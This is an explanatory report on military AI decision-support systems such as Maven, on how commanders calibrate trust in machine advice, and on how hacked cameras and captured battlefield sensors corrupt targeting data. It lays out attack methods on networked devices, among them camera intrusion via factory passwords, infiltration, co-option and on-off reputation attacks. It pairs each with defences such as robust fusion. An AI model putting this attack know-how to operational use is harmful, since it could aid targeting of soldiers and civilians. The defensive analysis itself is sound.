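# How far military commanders should trust machine advice

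## How machine advice reaches a military commander

A decision-support system is software that turns data into assessments or recommendations which a person may accept or reject. The first ones, from the 1970s, followed decision trees that experts wrote by hand. Newer ones learn patterns from large collections of examples (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, *Stop Saying "AI"*, 2026). A recommendation is any output that proposes a judgement or action to a commander, such as a label on a photograph, a ranked list of targets or a plan for an attack.

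### The commander and the staff

A commander decides what a force should try to do, what risks it should run and what it may attack. *Trusting machine intelligence* (Mayer, 2023) distinguishes command, the authority and responsibility for such decisions, from control, the processes that put them into effect. The officers and analysts on the commander's staff do most of the work behind a decision. They gather information, prepare options and advise the commander.

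Defense One (2026) describes how US forces divide the work of choosing targets. A commander asks for options. Intelligence officers use satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources to build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. A specialist called a weaponeer matches targets with the munitions available, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and operations officers use the plan to write orders for the units that will fly the missions.

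Software can enter at almost any of these steps. Wood and colleagues use the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of decision-making that the US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised, to show where. In the first two phases, the software sorts raw intelligence and assembles scattered data into a single picture. In the third, it generates courses of action and ranks them. The earlier role is easy to overlook because people may not think of it as advice, but an analyst who looks only at the images a program has flagged is already relying on the program to have screened out the rest correctly.

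### From sensor to decision

Suppose a drone films a vehicle parked under trees. The drone is a battlefield device, a term that covers any networked sensor, wearable, vehicle, drone or other connected object in or near military operations. Together these devices make up the Internet of Battlefield Things. The drone's data can be misleading from the start, because leaves may hide half the vehicle or the vehicle may be a wooden decoy. The enemy may also be spoofing the drone, which means sending it a false signal that passes for real, so that it records the wrong position.

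The video then crosses a network. If jamming delays it by twenty minutes, the picture is accurate and the vehicle is gone.

The next step is sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate. The software might join the video to a radar track and an intercepted radio call, then place a single symbol on a map. If the radar track belongs to a different vehicle, the symbol represents something that does not exist. Two reports from the same drone can be mistaken for independent confirmation. This step can also bring in old records, such as a database entry that was made years before a nearby building's present use began.

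An image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, might label a vehicle a tank with a stated confidence of, say, 90%. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a mild case of this, in which soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. A unit in the middle of a battle may not be able to reach the developers.

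A staff analyst reviews the label and can replay the video, look for other evidence and compare the location with the no-strike list. This step fails if the analyst is rushed or sees only the symbol on the map and not the video. It can also fail if the analyst rejects a correct label. The commander then decides using information that several people and programs have already filtered, so a decision that is reasonable given that information can still be wrong.

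Errors in damage reports can also carry over into the machine's next recommendations. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, software in the US system Maven can review damage reports after a strike and produce new target lists within minutes. If someone has logged a burnt decoy as a destroyed tank, the next list starts from a false count of what the enemy has left.

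### Advice that can be checked and advice that cannot

When a classifier labels an object a tank, the label is already right or wrong before the commander acts on it. A second sensor or a closer flight may show which. Developers can also test the classifier on thousands of images whose contents they already know and count its mistakes.

A commander can carry out only one plan of attack, so nobody learns what the others would have produced. Victory does not prove that the plan was the best available, since a weak enemy or good luck might explain it. The enemy may also react differently to different plans.

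CSET makes a closely related distinction between predictions that rest on physical laws, such as where a shell will land, and predictions about people, such as what the enemy will do. It holds that the uncertainty in predictions about people can never be eliminated. Accurate models of such behaviour are lacking, direct observations are few, and data about combat is scarce because combat is fairly rare. More sensors would help with some of this, but they would not reveal a decision the opposing commander has not yet made.

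Much military advice falls between a claim that the staff can easily check, such as a report of a tank, and a plan that they cannot test as a whole. "The man in this house is a fighter" is either true or false, but the staff may have no way to find out before a strike, or even afterwards. A commander who must act in five minutes also cannot check a claim that a patrol would need until tomorrow to verify. Even when the staff cannot test a whole plan, they can usually check parts of it, such as the range of a gun, the fuel a column needs or whether a bridge is still standing.

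Mayer sorts military AI into data analysis, autonomous systems and decision support, and argues that the potential consequences of misplaced trust grow in that order. The closer the software comes to proposing what commanders should do, the more serious its mistakes are likely to be and the harder they are to find beforehand.

### Reliability, trust and reliance

Reliability is how often a system gets a given task right under given conditions. A classifier might correctly identify 95 of 100 tanks in open desert but only 60 of 100 in a snowy forest. Averaging the two figures would understate its reliability in the desert and overstate it in the forest.

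Trust is a person's expectation that a system will be right or useful when they cannot fully check its output. An analyst who expects a classifier's next label to be correct before opening the image trusts the classifier. Reliance is what the person does with the advice, such as passing the label to the commander without opening the image. In their influential review *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and they point out that one can occur without the other. An operator may trust an automatic aid but leave it off because there is no time to engage it. An officer may also follow a system despite doubting it, because there is nothing else on which to base a decision.

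Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's reliability in the conditions at hand. The analyst who accepts the desert labels quickly but examines the forest ones by eye has it. The idea comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Lee and See trace it to work by Muir in 1987 and by Lee and Moray in 1994, and they add some finer measures:

- Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a system goes from poor to excellent and the user's trust barely moves, resolution is low.
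- Functional specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions. A user might trust a program to find vehicles and distrust it to tell a tank from a tractor.
- Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows changes from moment to moment, such as fog rolling in.

Functional specificity seems especially hard to achieve with large military platforms, which put many different functions behind one screen.

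Lee and See also write that trust in automation can rest on its performance (what it has done so far), its process (how it works) or its purpose (why its designers built it). Software that labels tanks can have a long record of performance, but software that proposes plans of attack has hardly any. That leaves process and purpose, and few officers can inspect how a machine-learning system arrives at a plan. In *Trust in AI*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, Balis and O'Neill regard trust in the surrounding organisation as harder to get right, and arguably more critical, than trust in the software's inputs, process or outputs.

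Commanders can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on a machine too much, either by following its wrong advice (an error of commission) or by missing what it failed to report (an error of omission). Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

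Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been better. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named the phenomenon and found that people often chose a human forecaster over a statistical algorithm even after watching the algorithm do better, because they lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human when both made the same mistake. A staff officer who stops using a good classifier after one embarrassing error shows the same tendency.

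### Maven and other systems in use

The main current example of a military decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies to the US armed forces. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 with Google as an early partner, Democracy Now! reports. Google withdrew after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter against the work.

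Maven combines objects detected in drone video with satellite imagery, troop records, logistics and the state of supply chains, according to Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. Katrina Manson, a reporter who has written a book on the project, described it to Democracy Now! as "Google Earth for war", a map with white dots that each carry coordinates, elevation, what stands there and whether it is friendly or hostile. Probasco describes how the Army's version also helps soldiers identify and choose targets, sends strike requests up the chain of command for approval, and stores the damage assessments afterwards. The older manual process left room for errors at each of these steps. Having everything in one place should remove some of them, but a mistake in the shared picture then reaches everyone who works from it.

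Use of the system has grown fast. A contract in May 2024 was meant to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations by region or function (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). It had about 50,000 users by January 2026. By September it had more than 100,000, a Pentagon official told a conference (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every echelon of the commands it covers from October 1, and the Coast Guard included Maven in its own plans in November (Harper 2026, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). Many users do not work on targeting. Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*), and the Pentagon's AI chief said it has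 replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

The best-known claim about Maven's performance is Probasco's report that the 18th Airborne Corps, using the system with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff and is reputed to be the most efficient in US military history. The result is impressive, but it compares exercises with a war, and it measures headcount. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco for a different claim, a hundredfold cut in targeting time. Neither figure shows what share of targets the corps' cell identified correctly. The corps' deputy commander gave the system a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*.

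Army leaders hope to go further and make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people split these decisions equally, with one person on each, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

The United States used Maven on a large scale in the war with Iran that began in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that American forces hit more than 2,000 targets in roughly the first week, 1,000 of them within 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, put the total at more than 5,500 in a March 11 video covered by DefenseScoop. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, later credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Cooper said that AI let his planners do hours or days of work in seconds. Defense One notes that Pentagon policy still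 requires humans to select every target.

These totals come from officials with an interest in the system's success. They measure volume but do not show how many of the targets Maven proposed, how many the staff rejected, or how many were misidentified on the map.

Other armed forces have comparable tools. According to Kahn and colleagues, Ukraine uses Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to pool battlefield sensor data and derive recommendations from it, and Israel has used Gospel and Lavender to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza. Palantir also sells MetaConstellation, which draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts, and lets users query it in plain English. Wood and colleagues take that description largely from Palantir, and they complain that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without examining it.

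## Networked sensors and devices as targets and as weapons

Maven, Delta and similar systems use data from devices within the enemy's reach. The enemy can shoot down a drone, jam a radio, pick up a lost tablet or log in to a street camera, and a commander hundreds of kilometres away may see no sign of it on the map.

### From a research agenda to fielded systems

In November 2015 the US Army Research Laboratory brought scientists and military experts together to plan research on networks of military devices. Kott, Swami and West (2016) summarised the results in *The Internet of Battle Things*. They expected sensors, munitions, vehicles, robots and wearable devices to collect information, share it and coordinate their actions with little human help. They thought such networks would probably dominate warfare in 20 to 30 years.

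They also expected armies to use devices they did not own. A brigade fighting in a very large city would use the networks and sensors already there, and the meeting's participants thought a million devices per square kilometre was a reasonable number to study. Nobody could read everything that so many devices produce, and the participants guessed that software would have to shrink the data by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup> before it reached a person. Kott and colleagues saw a key risk that the filtered information might lead someone to do worse than they would have without it.

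Armed forces have since fielded many of the parts. *Securing the Instrumented Battle Space* (Whelihan, 2018), a threat study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, lists the Reaper drone, the PackBot ground robot and a logistics system through which F-35 fighters report their own maintenance needs. Ukraine has installed thousands of cheap microphones to detect Russian drones by their engine noise. The network that manages itself is further off. *Digital Twins for Internet of Battlespace Things (IoBT) Coalitions* (2025) still only proposes a design for linking the devices of allied forces.

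Civilians have installed far more sensors than any army. About 1.2 billion internet-connected cameras now operate worldwide, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use cameras to track troops, military targets in Israel, Ukraine*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation from October 2026. In a 2016 study, *The Military Benefits and Risks of the Internet of Things* (2019), the Army Science Board, which advises the US Army, suggested that within five to ten years soldiers could use data from an adversary's "smart cities", such as traffic and building occupancy, to choose routes and locate targets. It also judged commercial devices too insecure for the Army's own critical missions.

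### Why the devices are hard to protect

Whelihan points out that guarding the building that houses a headquarters' computers achieves little if those computers exchange data with a compromised device elsewhere. Every added device is another possible way in, and an army with thousands of them may not know exactly where each one is.

The devices also come from many makers, and Kott and colleagues expected commercial products to go on lacking common standards, partly because each manufacturer wants to control its own market. A unit that borrows a city's sensors cannot assume that they work as advertised and has to learn during the operation how they perform. It usually cannot repair them either. An army can order its own units to install a software update, but it may not know who owns a camera above a shop.

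Small devices have little computing power for security. Some popular chips have two kilobytes of working memory, and a long encryption key can fill a quarter of that. Many devices run without an operating system and can barely check their own behaviour, so an intruder may stay in them for a long time.

Batteries also limit how much data a sensor can send. Whelihan puts the energy needed to send one bit by low-power radio at about 3.5 millionths of a joule, and calculates that a small 160 milliamp-hour battery could send at most 164.5 million bits. This calculation seems to leave out the battery's voltage. At the 3.7 volts usual for this type, the limit is about 600 million bits, or 76 megabytes. That is still only a couple of minutes of high-definition video, and sending it would leave no energy to run the sensor.

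Soldiers carry these devices close to the enemy, lose them, lend them and swap them, and they often have more immediate worries than security. Whelihan gives the example of a soldier under rifle fire who lets a phone app use the GPS receiver, although a compromised app could reveal the soldier's location and draw artillery fire. Kott (2018), in *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things*, argues that devices will need some ability to deal with an adversary on their own, or they will not survive long enough to be useful.

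### Devices as targets

Any device that transmits can give away its position. Two receivers in different places can each measure the direction a signal comes from, and the transmitter lies where the two lines cross. Encryption does not prevent this, because it hides only the content of a message. Military devices are more exposed than household ones. Kott and colleagues expected civilian signals to travel only a few metres by radio before entering a cable, while military signals would have to cover at least a few kilometres.

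An enemy can also learn from the pattern of messages. If many radios report to one vehicle, that vehicle is probably a command post. Kott and colleagues hoped that dense and varied traffic would make this analysis harder.

In the first minutes of 2023, Ukrainian rockets hit a school building in occupied Makiivka and killed 89 Russian soldiers, by the Russian defence ministry's count. It was one of Russia's heaviest single losses in Ukraine. The ministry said Ukraine had found the soldiers because they were using their phones against orders. That may be true, but it also shifted blame from the officers who had housed so many men in one building, as some Russian war bloggers complained at the time.

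Networked devices can reveal military information even when nobody intercepts their data. In November 2017 the fitness app Strava published a world map of its users' runs and bicycle rides, with the names removed. Two months later an Australian student, Nathan Ruser, noticed that the map traced the outlines of military bases in countries such as Syria and Afghanistan, where few other people used the app. Removing the names gave individual runners some protection but did not hide the bases.

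The evidence for another well-known case is weaker than it looks. Whelihan writes that Ukrainian gunners used a phone app to calculate artillery fire, that a compromised version reported their locations to Russian forces, and that lives were lost. The security company CrowdStrike made the claim in December 2016. Ukraine's defence ministry denied the losses, and CrowdStrike sharply reduced its estimate of them after the research institute whose figures it had used objected.

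An enemy may prefer to silence a device. Kott and colleagues list physical attack, directed-energy weapons, radio jamming, cut cables and the loss of electrical power as ways this can happen. A commander should be able to tell whether a sensor has stopped working or the road it watches is empty, but that depends on whether the software shows which sensors have stopped reporting. If it shows only what the remaining sensors detect, that part of the map looks empty in both cases.

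An enemy can do more lasting harm by capturing a sensor than by destroying it, because a captured sensor may seem to be working normally instead of leaving a gap. Whelihan assumes that a state with enough time can extract everything a captured device holds, including the secret keys that identify it to the network. The enemy can then connect its own device under the stolen identity.

### Hacked cameras

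The best-documented recent cases of an enemy exploiting the other side's devices involve cameras. Unit 26165 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, began trying to break into cameras on a large scale as early as March 2022. The NSA, FBI and partner agencies wrote in *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies* (2025) that the unit probably used private cameras near border crossings, military installations and railway stations to track aid entering Ukraine. The unit also watched municipal traffic cameras. In a sample of more than 10,000 targeted cameras, 81% of the attempts were in Ukraine and 9.9% in Romania, with most of the rest in Poland, Hungary and Slovakia. These figures count attempts, whether or not they succeeded. Germany's domestic intelligence service, BfV (2025), added that the unit was possibly trying to enable sabotage and military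 attacks.

According to *Russische statelijke actoren compromitteren IP-camera's in Europa voor militaire doeleinden*, a July 2026 warning from the Dutch services AIVD and MIVD, at least one Russian service runs image-recognition software over footage from hacked IP cameras to search for military vehicles and their loads. In Ukraine, Russia has used information from the cameras in attempts to kill soldiers and destroy equipment. The Dutch services had not seen it used for attacks outside Ukraine. They say the cameras are often fairly easy to hack because many still have their factory passwords and outdated software.

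Ukraine's supporters have used the same method. In *軍 헬기 위치까지 추적"⋯전쟁 정보망 된 민간 CCTV*, a Korean account of the Wall Street Journal's findings, 정 (2026) reports that the hacker group Team OneFist broke into cameras in occupied Crimea in 2022, tracked Russian military helicopters and passed information about an air base to Ukraine's armed forces. In 2024 Russia hacked webcams in a residential part of Kyiv to find targets and make its missile strikes more accurate.

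The most consequential reported case is Israel's use of traffic cameras in Tehran before an airstrike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026. *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* (Berman, 2026) relays a Financial Times account that Israel had gained access to the cameras years earlier. One camera happened to show where Khamenei's guards parked their cars, and analysts gradually built files on the guards' addresses, working hours and assignments. Software helped sort the mass of data. On the day of the strike, Israel and the United States also disrupted mobile phone service on the street, so anyone calling to warn the guards would get a busy signal.

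Lawfare notes that live feeds from the cameras, together with penetrated phone networks, reportedly confirmed that Khamenei's meeting was going ahead. The cameras' contribution is hard to judge because the CIA also had a human source and the account rests on anonymous officials. Those officials have a reason to credit the cameras if they want to protect an informant.

Iran has done much the same in Israel. The Jerusalem Post cites Yossi Karadi, head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, as saying that Iranian hackers got into a street camera overlooking the Weizmann Institute of Science shortly before a ballistic missile hit the institute in June 2025. In early 2026 a poultry farmer near the Lebanese border noticed that his camera's language settings had changed to Arabic. Investigators found that hackers had broken into it and that it had a view of Israeli security activity. By October,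 according to 정, Israeli authorities had counted about 250 important cameras that hackers linked to Iran had entered that year, some of them near bases and troop assembly areas.

*New Amazon Threat Intelligence findings*, published by Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, presents two further cases as proof of a link between hacking and missile strikes. In one, an Iranian group gained access to a server with live camera streams from Jerusalem on 17 June 2025, six days before Iran fired missiles at the city. Israeli authorities said at the time that Iran was using hacked cameras to adjust its aim, which supports the connection. In the other, a group that analysts associate with Iran's Revolutionary Guards searched for one ship's location on 27 January 2024, and on 1 February the US military reported that Houthi forces in Yemen had fired a missile at that ship. AWS calls the correlation "unmistakable".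 The timing is suspicious, but it does not show that the Houthis received the location, and the missile was ineffective.

Cameras appeal to military planners because they show what is at a location now. Amazon's Steve Schmidt told CyberScoop that they let planners adjust their targeting while weapons are in flight. They can also show the damage afterwards. This gives the enemy's decision-support systems the same sort of material that Maven uses, collected by devices the target's side bought.

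### Intrusion, floods of traffic and physical harm

Attackers can also use a hacked device to reach something more valuable. The NSA, FBI and partner agencies describe how Unit 26165 took over small office and home routers close to its targets and sent its traffic through them, so that the connections seemed to come from nearby. The unit also exploited the trust between companies that did business with each other. In March 2026, Karadi reported that his directorate had blocked 50 attempts to hack cameras, which he said could have given access to wider networks.

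Attackers can use many weak devices together to overwhelm a strong one. The Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked webcams and home routers, flooded internet services with traffic until legitimate users could not reach them. Mirai targeted civilian services and needed a very large number of devices. A battlefield radio network has much less spare capacity, so a smaller flood might delay a report until it is no longer useful.

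Direct physical harm is rarer. Whelihan's main example is Stuxnet, malicious software that reached an Iranian nuclear facility on an infected USB drive and damaged its equipment. The pager attack in Lebanon needed no break-in. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of the armed group Hezbollah exploded, and hand-held radios exploded the next day. The blasts killed dozens of people, including two children, and injured roughly 3,000. Two months later, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged that he had approved the operation.

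Israeli agents had hidden explosives in the pagers before Hezbollah received them. Hezbollah had switched to pagers because it feared Israel could trace its members' phones. An ordinary pager only receives signals, so it does not reveal its owner's location. This precaution left the group dependent on a supplier it could not check. Armies that buy commercial parts have a milder form of the same problem. Whelihan warns that many chips come from overseas factories and may be counterfeit or contain hidden malicious circuits.

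### A threat model for one squad

A threat model sets out what a system is for, who might attack it, how, and with what consequences. Whelihan builds one around an imagined squad whose members each wear a heart-rate monitor, a temperature sensor and an accelerometer. A counter on each rifle records the shots fired. Each soldier's wearable computer gathers the readings and sends them by Wi-Fi to a collection point on a vehicle, which forwards them by satellite to a commander thousands of miles away. The commander can then see when the squad is running low on ammunition and send more.

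Whelihan starts with the questions an attacker would ask. What is the information worth, and what would it be worth to deny it to its owner? Could the device be used against that owner? How exposed is it, how long would an intrusion go unnoticed, and could the attacker move from there to other parts of the system? Four methods of attack follow:

- Blinding means jamming the radio link, so that the squad's readings stop arriving.
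- Infiltration means connecting the attacker's own device to the network as if it were a valid one.
- Co-option means hacking a genuine device and exploiting the trust that the rest of the network already places in it.
- Repurposing means hacking a genuine device and using it in the attacker's network, as Israel reportedly did with Tehran's cameras.

Infiltration and co-option matter most for machine advice because they let the enemy supply false readings, which can distort an estimate that combines several sources. For example, a false count of shots fired could send ammunition to the wrong squad.

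The weakest points in the chain are at the end where the data originates, and strong protection at headquarters does not make up for them. Whelihan treats the satellite link as secure, as long as its keys are loaded properly and its encryption is left on. The cable inside the vehicle carries unencrypted data, but an attacker would first have to reach it. The squad's Wi-Fi is probably the most exposed part, since an enemy close enough to fight the squad is also close enough to reach its network. The wearable computers are the most likely to go missing.

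The model is a design exercise. It shows where an attack could happen, and gives no figures for how often one would succeed.

### What protection costs

Emission control means limiting when, how strongly and in which direction a force transmits. It can be as simple as switching off phones or as demanding as complete radio silence. A narrow beam is harder to intercept than a broadcast, but someone has to keep it pointed at the receiver, which is difficult on the move. Transmitting less also gives the commander less information. A patrol that reports once an hour is harder to find than one that reports every ten seconds, but its symbol on the commander's map may be almost an hour old.

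Whelihan's design connects the sensors on a soldier's body by cable, which saves power and leaves an eavesdropper ten metres away no signal to pick up. The link to the rifle still has to be wireless, because a cable would get in the way.

Encryption uses power and processing time. Whelihan advises putting authentication first on the smallest devices, which means proving that a reading comes from the right device and that nobody has altered it. A single soldier's temperature is not much of a secret, but a forged reading can corrupt the overall picture. The drawback of skipping encryption is that anyone who intercepts a reading can read it.

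Devices have to prove their identity when they join a network. If a rifle takes 30 seconds to do this, the delay does not matter in a depot, but during a mission the squad would disappear from the commander's screen for those 30 seconds. An enemy who can force devices to keep repeating the process can also drain their batteries. Designers can limit how often a device will respond, but the device then needs a clock.

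Physical protection has to cover the whole life of a device, from the factory until someone destroys its keys. Tamper-resistant cases make the device heavier and bulkier, and some designs need constant power. If the device protects secret information, certification by the US National Security Agency can add one or two years, by which time cheap commercial electronics may be out of date. Whelihan suggests using short-lived keys more, so that a captured device would hold less worth stealing.

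Planning for the loss of devices may be more realistic than trying to prevent it. If each device has its own key, an army can block a missing one and keep the others running, but a shared key has to be replaced on every device. Kott and colleagues propose "disposable" security for very large networks, in which the army disconnects any device it suspects. This works if another sensor covers the same ground. In a thinly covered area, an enemy could open a gap by making an uncompromised sensor look suspicious.

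Kott and colleagues also suggest setting up decoy networks and planting misleading information in some of an army's devices to confuse eavesdroppers. The army then has to keep track of which information is false. Software that detects unusual behaviour could help find intruders, but it uses computing power and bandwidth, and a patient enemy can train it to treat a false pattern as normal.

Protecting civilian cameras usually reduces what people can see through them. AIVD and MIVD advise owners to point them away from transport routes, block out sensitive parts of the picture and keep live streams off the public internet. Israeli investigators helped the poultry farmer secure his camera and turn it away from the military activity. Ukraine has secured or blocked about 40,000 risky cameras since 2022, according to 정. Legitimate users also lose access to any cameras it blocked, and those users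 may include Ukraine's own police and air defences.

Kott and colleagues expected soldiers to use a network less once they feared that the enemy controlled part of it, even if they were wrong. An enemy who hacks a few devices and lets this be known may therefore make soldiers rely less on thousands of sound ones.

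## How false or outdated data becomes a confident recommendation

An enemy who controls a camera or a radio still has to get false readings past software that compares them with readings from other devices. Depending on how the software combines the readings, it can cancel a mistake or make the mistake look more certain.

### Combining readings with Bayes' rule

Suppose one in ten vehicles on a road is hostile. A sensor flags 90% of the hostile vehicles and 10% of the harmless ones, so a hostile vehicle is nine times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one. Out of 100 vehicles, the sensor flags 9 of the 10 hostile ones and 9 of the 90 harmless ones. A flagged vehicle therefore has a 50% chance of being hostile.

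Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the same answer. In its simplest form, it multiplies the odds before the reading by how many times more likely the reading is if the vehicle is hostile than if it is not. The odds that the vehicle is hostile start at 1 to 9, and multiplying by nine makes them 9 to 9, or even. If another sensor also flags the vehicle, the odds rise to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. A third flag raises them to 81 to 1, or about 99%.

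Each multiplication is valid only if the new sensor makes its mistakes independently of the others. If the second report merely repeats the first, the correct probability is still 50%. Software that treats the copy as new evidence will show 90%, which looks the same as a 90% based on two independent sensors.

The staff often cannot tell whether a second report is a copy of the first. If they think there is an even chance that it is, the probability that the reports are correct is about 63%. This is closer to the 50% for a copy than to the 90% for a separate sensor because a copy always agrees with the original, while a separate sensor sometimes disagrees, so agreement makes copying more likely.

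Separate sensors can also make the same mistake without exchanging data. Two drones may film the same wooden decoy, or two classifiers trained on the same photographs may mistake the same tractor for a tank. Before counting how many sensors agree, an analyst should ask what could fool all of them at once.

### One report by two routes

Engineers call the repeated use of one source "data incest". Stone Soup's *Avoiding Data Incest*, a tutorial for software that tracks moving objects, demonstrates it with two simulated sensors and three targets over one minute. One sensor sends its readings straight to a central computer. It also sends them to another computer, which merges them with the other sensor's readings and passes the result to the central computer. The central computer therefore counts the first sensor twice. The central computer's estimates had less uncertainty than those from a network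 without the extra link, although both networks had identical measurements. The tutorial warns that a naive observer might mistake this for better performance.

Removing the link solves the problem in the simulation. An army may want to keep it in case jamming cuts the other route, but a spare route also allows the same report to arrive twice. McLaughlin, Evans and Krishnamurthy (2005), in *A graph theoretic approach to data incest management in network centric warfare*, studied how varying message delays cause the same problem. A unit can mistake a late copy for a new observation, or get its own estimate back from a neighbour and grow more certain of it.

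Software could in principle record where every piece of an estimate came from. In *Decentralized Data Fusion*, Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues consider this cumbersome or even impossible in practice, and recommend cautious rules such as covariance intersection. Suppose two reports put a vehicle at the same spot, each with a typical error of 10 metres in every direction. Ordinary fusion assumes the reports are independent and reduces the error to about 7 metres. Covariance intersection averages their precision instead of adding it, so the error stays at 10 metres. This is safe if one report is a copy of the other, but it wastes information if they are independent.

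### Averages that can withstand a lying sensor

An enemy who controls a sensor may use it to send false readings. Researchers call such a sensor "Byzantine". *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) assumes that a Byzantine sensor usually cannot access the other sensors' reports. *Capacity of Cooperative Fusion in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors* considers a harder case, in which the Byzantine sensors coordinate and the attacker fully knows how the network combines sensor reports.

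Suppose five sensors measure the distance to a vehicle as 10, 10, 11, 11 and 60 kilometres. The mean is 20.4, which is far from every reading. The median, the middle value when the readings are in order, is 11. If the false reading were 600 instead of 60, the mean would jump to 128.4 and the median would still be 11. A trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest readings and averages the rest, gives about 10.7.

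The median of the sensor readings stays reliable as long as fewer than half the sensors report false values. If two of five sensors do, the readings might be 10, 10, 11, 60 and 60, and the median is still 11. If a third sensor also falsely reported 60, the median would be 60. A trimmed mean that discards the highest and lowest quarters of the readings stays reliable as long as fewer than a quarter of the sensors report false values.

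These limits appear in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a finance paper whose statistics apply equally to military sensors. It also shows that the median's protection reduces precision. When no readings are falsified and sensor errors follow a bell curve, the variance of the median is about 1.57 times that of the mean, so an army would need roughly 157 sensors with the median to get the precision of 100 with the mean. *Secure State Estimation with Byzantine Sensors* (2019) proves that, under its model of attack, a trimmed mean is the best possible estimator for sensors of the same type.

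*A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) describes a method that looks for the sensors that agree best. The designer first decides how many sensors an attacker might control. If that number is one out of five, the software examines every group of four and keeps the group whose readings are closest to their average. In the example, it would keep 10, 10, 11 and 11 and return their average, 10.5.

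This method also needs most of the data to be uncompromised. Lee, Kim and Shim (2020), in *Fully Distributed Resilient State Estimation based on Distributed Median Solver*, call the task "hopeless" otherwise, because the false measurements can take any value, including mutually consistent values.

In *Future OE Mission Command and Future OE Decision Cycles*, written at the US Military Academy, James (2019) suggests that armies measure critical quantities with several sensors and use a vote to find the compromised ones. This should work best where there are many sensors. If only two cover a road and they disagree, the software can show that something is wrong but not which sensor to believe.

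An enemy may also gain a majority without compromising most of the real devices one by one. It can take over one router that carries three of the five readings, or connect enough fake devices to outnumber the real ones.

### Scoring the devices

Software can also judge a device by its record. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a method for online trade that engineers have since applied to networked devices. In its simplest form, the score is:

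(good reports + 1) / (good reports + bad reports + 2)

Engineers call this a trust or reputation score, although it estimates a device's reliability. A new device starts at 1/2, because nobody has evidence either way. One with 98 good reports scores 99/100.

If that device then sends five false reports, its score falls only to 99/105, or 0.94. It would have to send 98 false reports to fall to 0.5. A device with only eight good reports would drop from 0.9 to 0.6 after five false ones. The devices with the best records are therefore the most valuable for an enemy to capture.

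Jøsang and Ismail describe a case on eBay in which three men tried to sell a fake painting for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned through honest sales and by praising each other. The buyer became suspicious just before paying. Jøsang and Ismail conclude that someone can build a good reputation and then use it to commit one large fraud.

The score reacts slowly because the calculation assumes that behaviour never changes, which ElSalamouny et al. (2009) describe as a fixed probability of success for each participant. The assumption may suit a sensor with a steady fault, but not one that an enemy has just captured.

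Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is to discount old reports. Before adding each new report, the software multiplies the existing totals by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, a report's weight falls from 1 to 0.9 after one more report, 0.81 after two and about 0.35 after ten. The table shows one device with and without this discount.

| The device's record | Score without forgetting | Score with a factor of 0.9 |
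|---|---|---|
| No reports yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 98 good reports | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Then 5 false reports | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Then 5 more good reports | 0.95 | 0.72 |

Forgetting exposes the change much sooner, but it also lets the device win back its reputation quickly, and an honest sensor loses its good score after a few minutes of fog. An enemy can exploit the quick recovery by alternating between good and bad behaviour, which researchers call an on-off attack. Several designs try to prevent this:

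- *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) makes the score fall faster than it rises.
- *Trustworthy mobile edge caching* (2026) slows the rise, so that a few good results cannot earn a high score.
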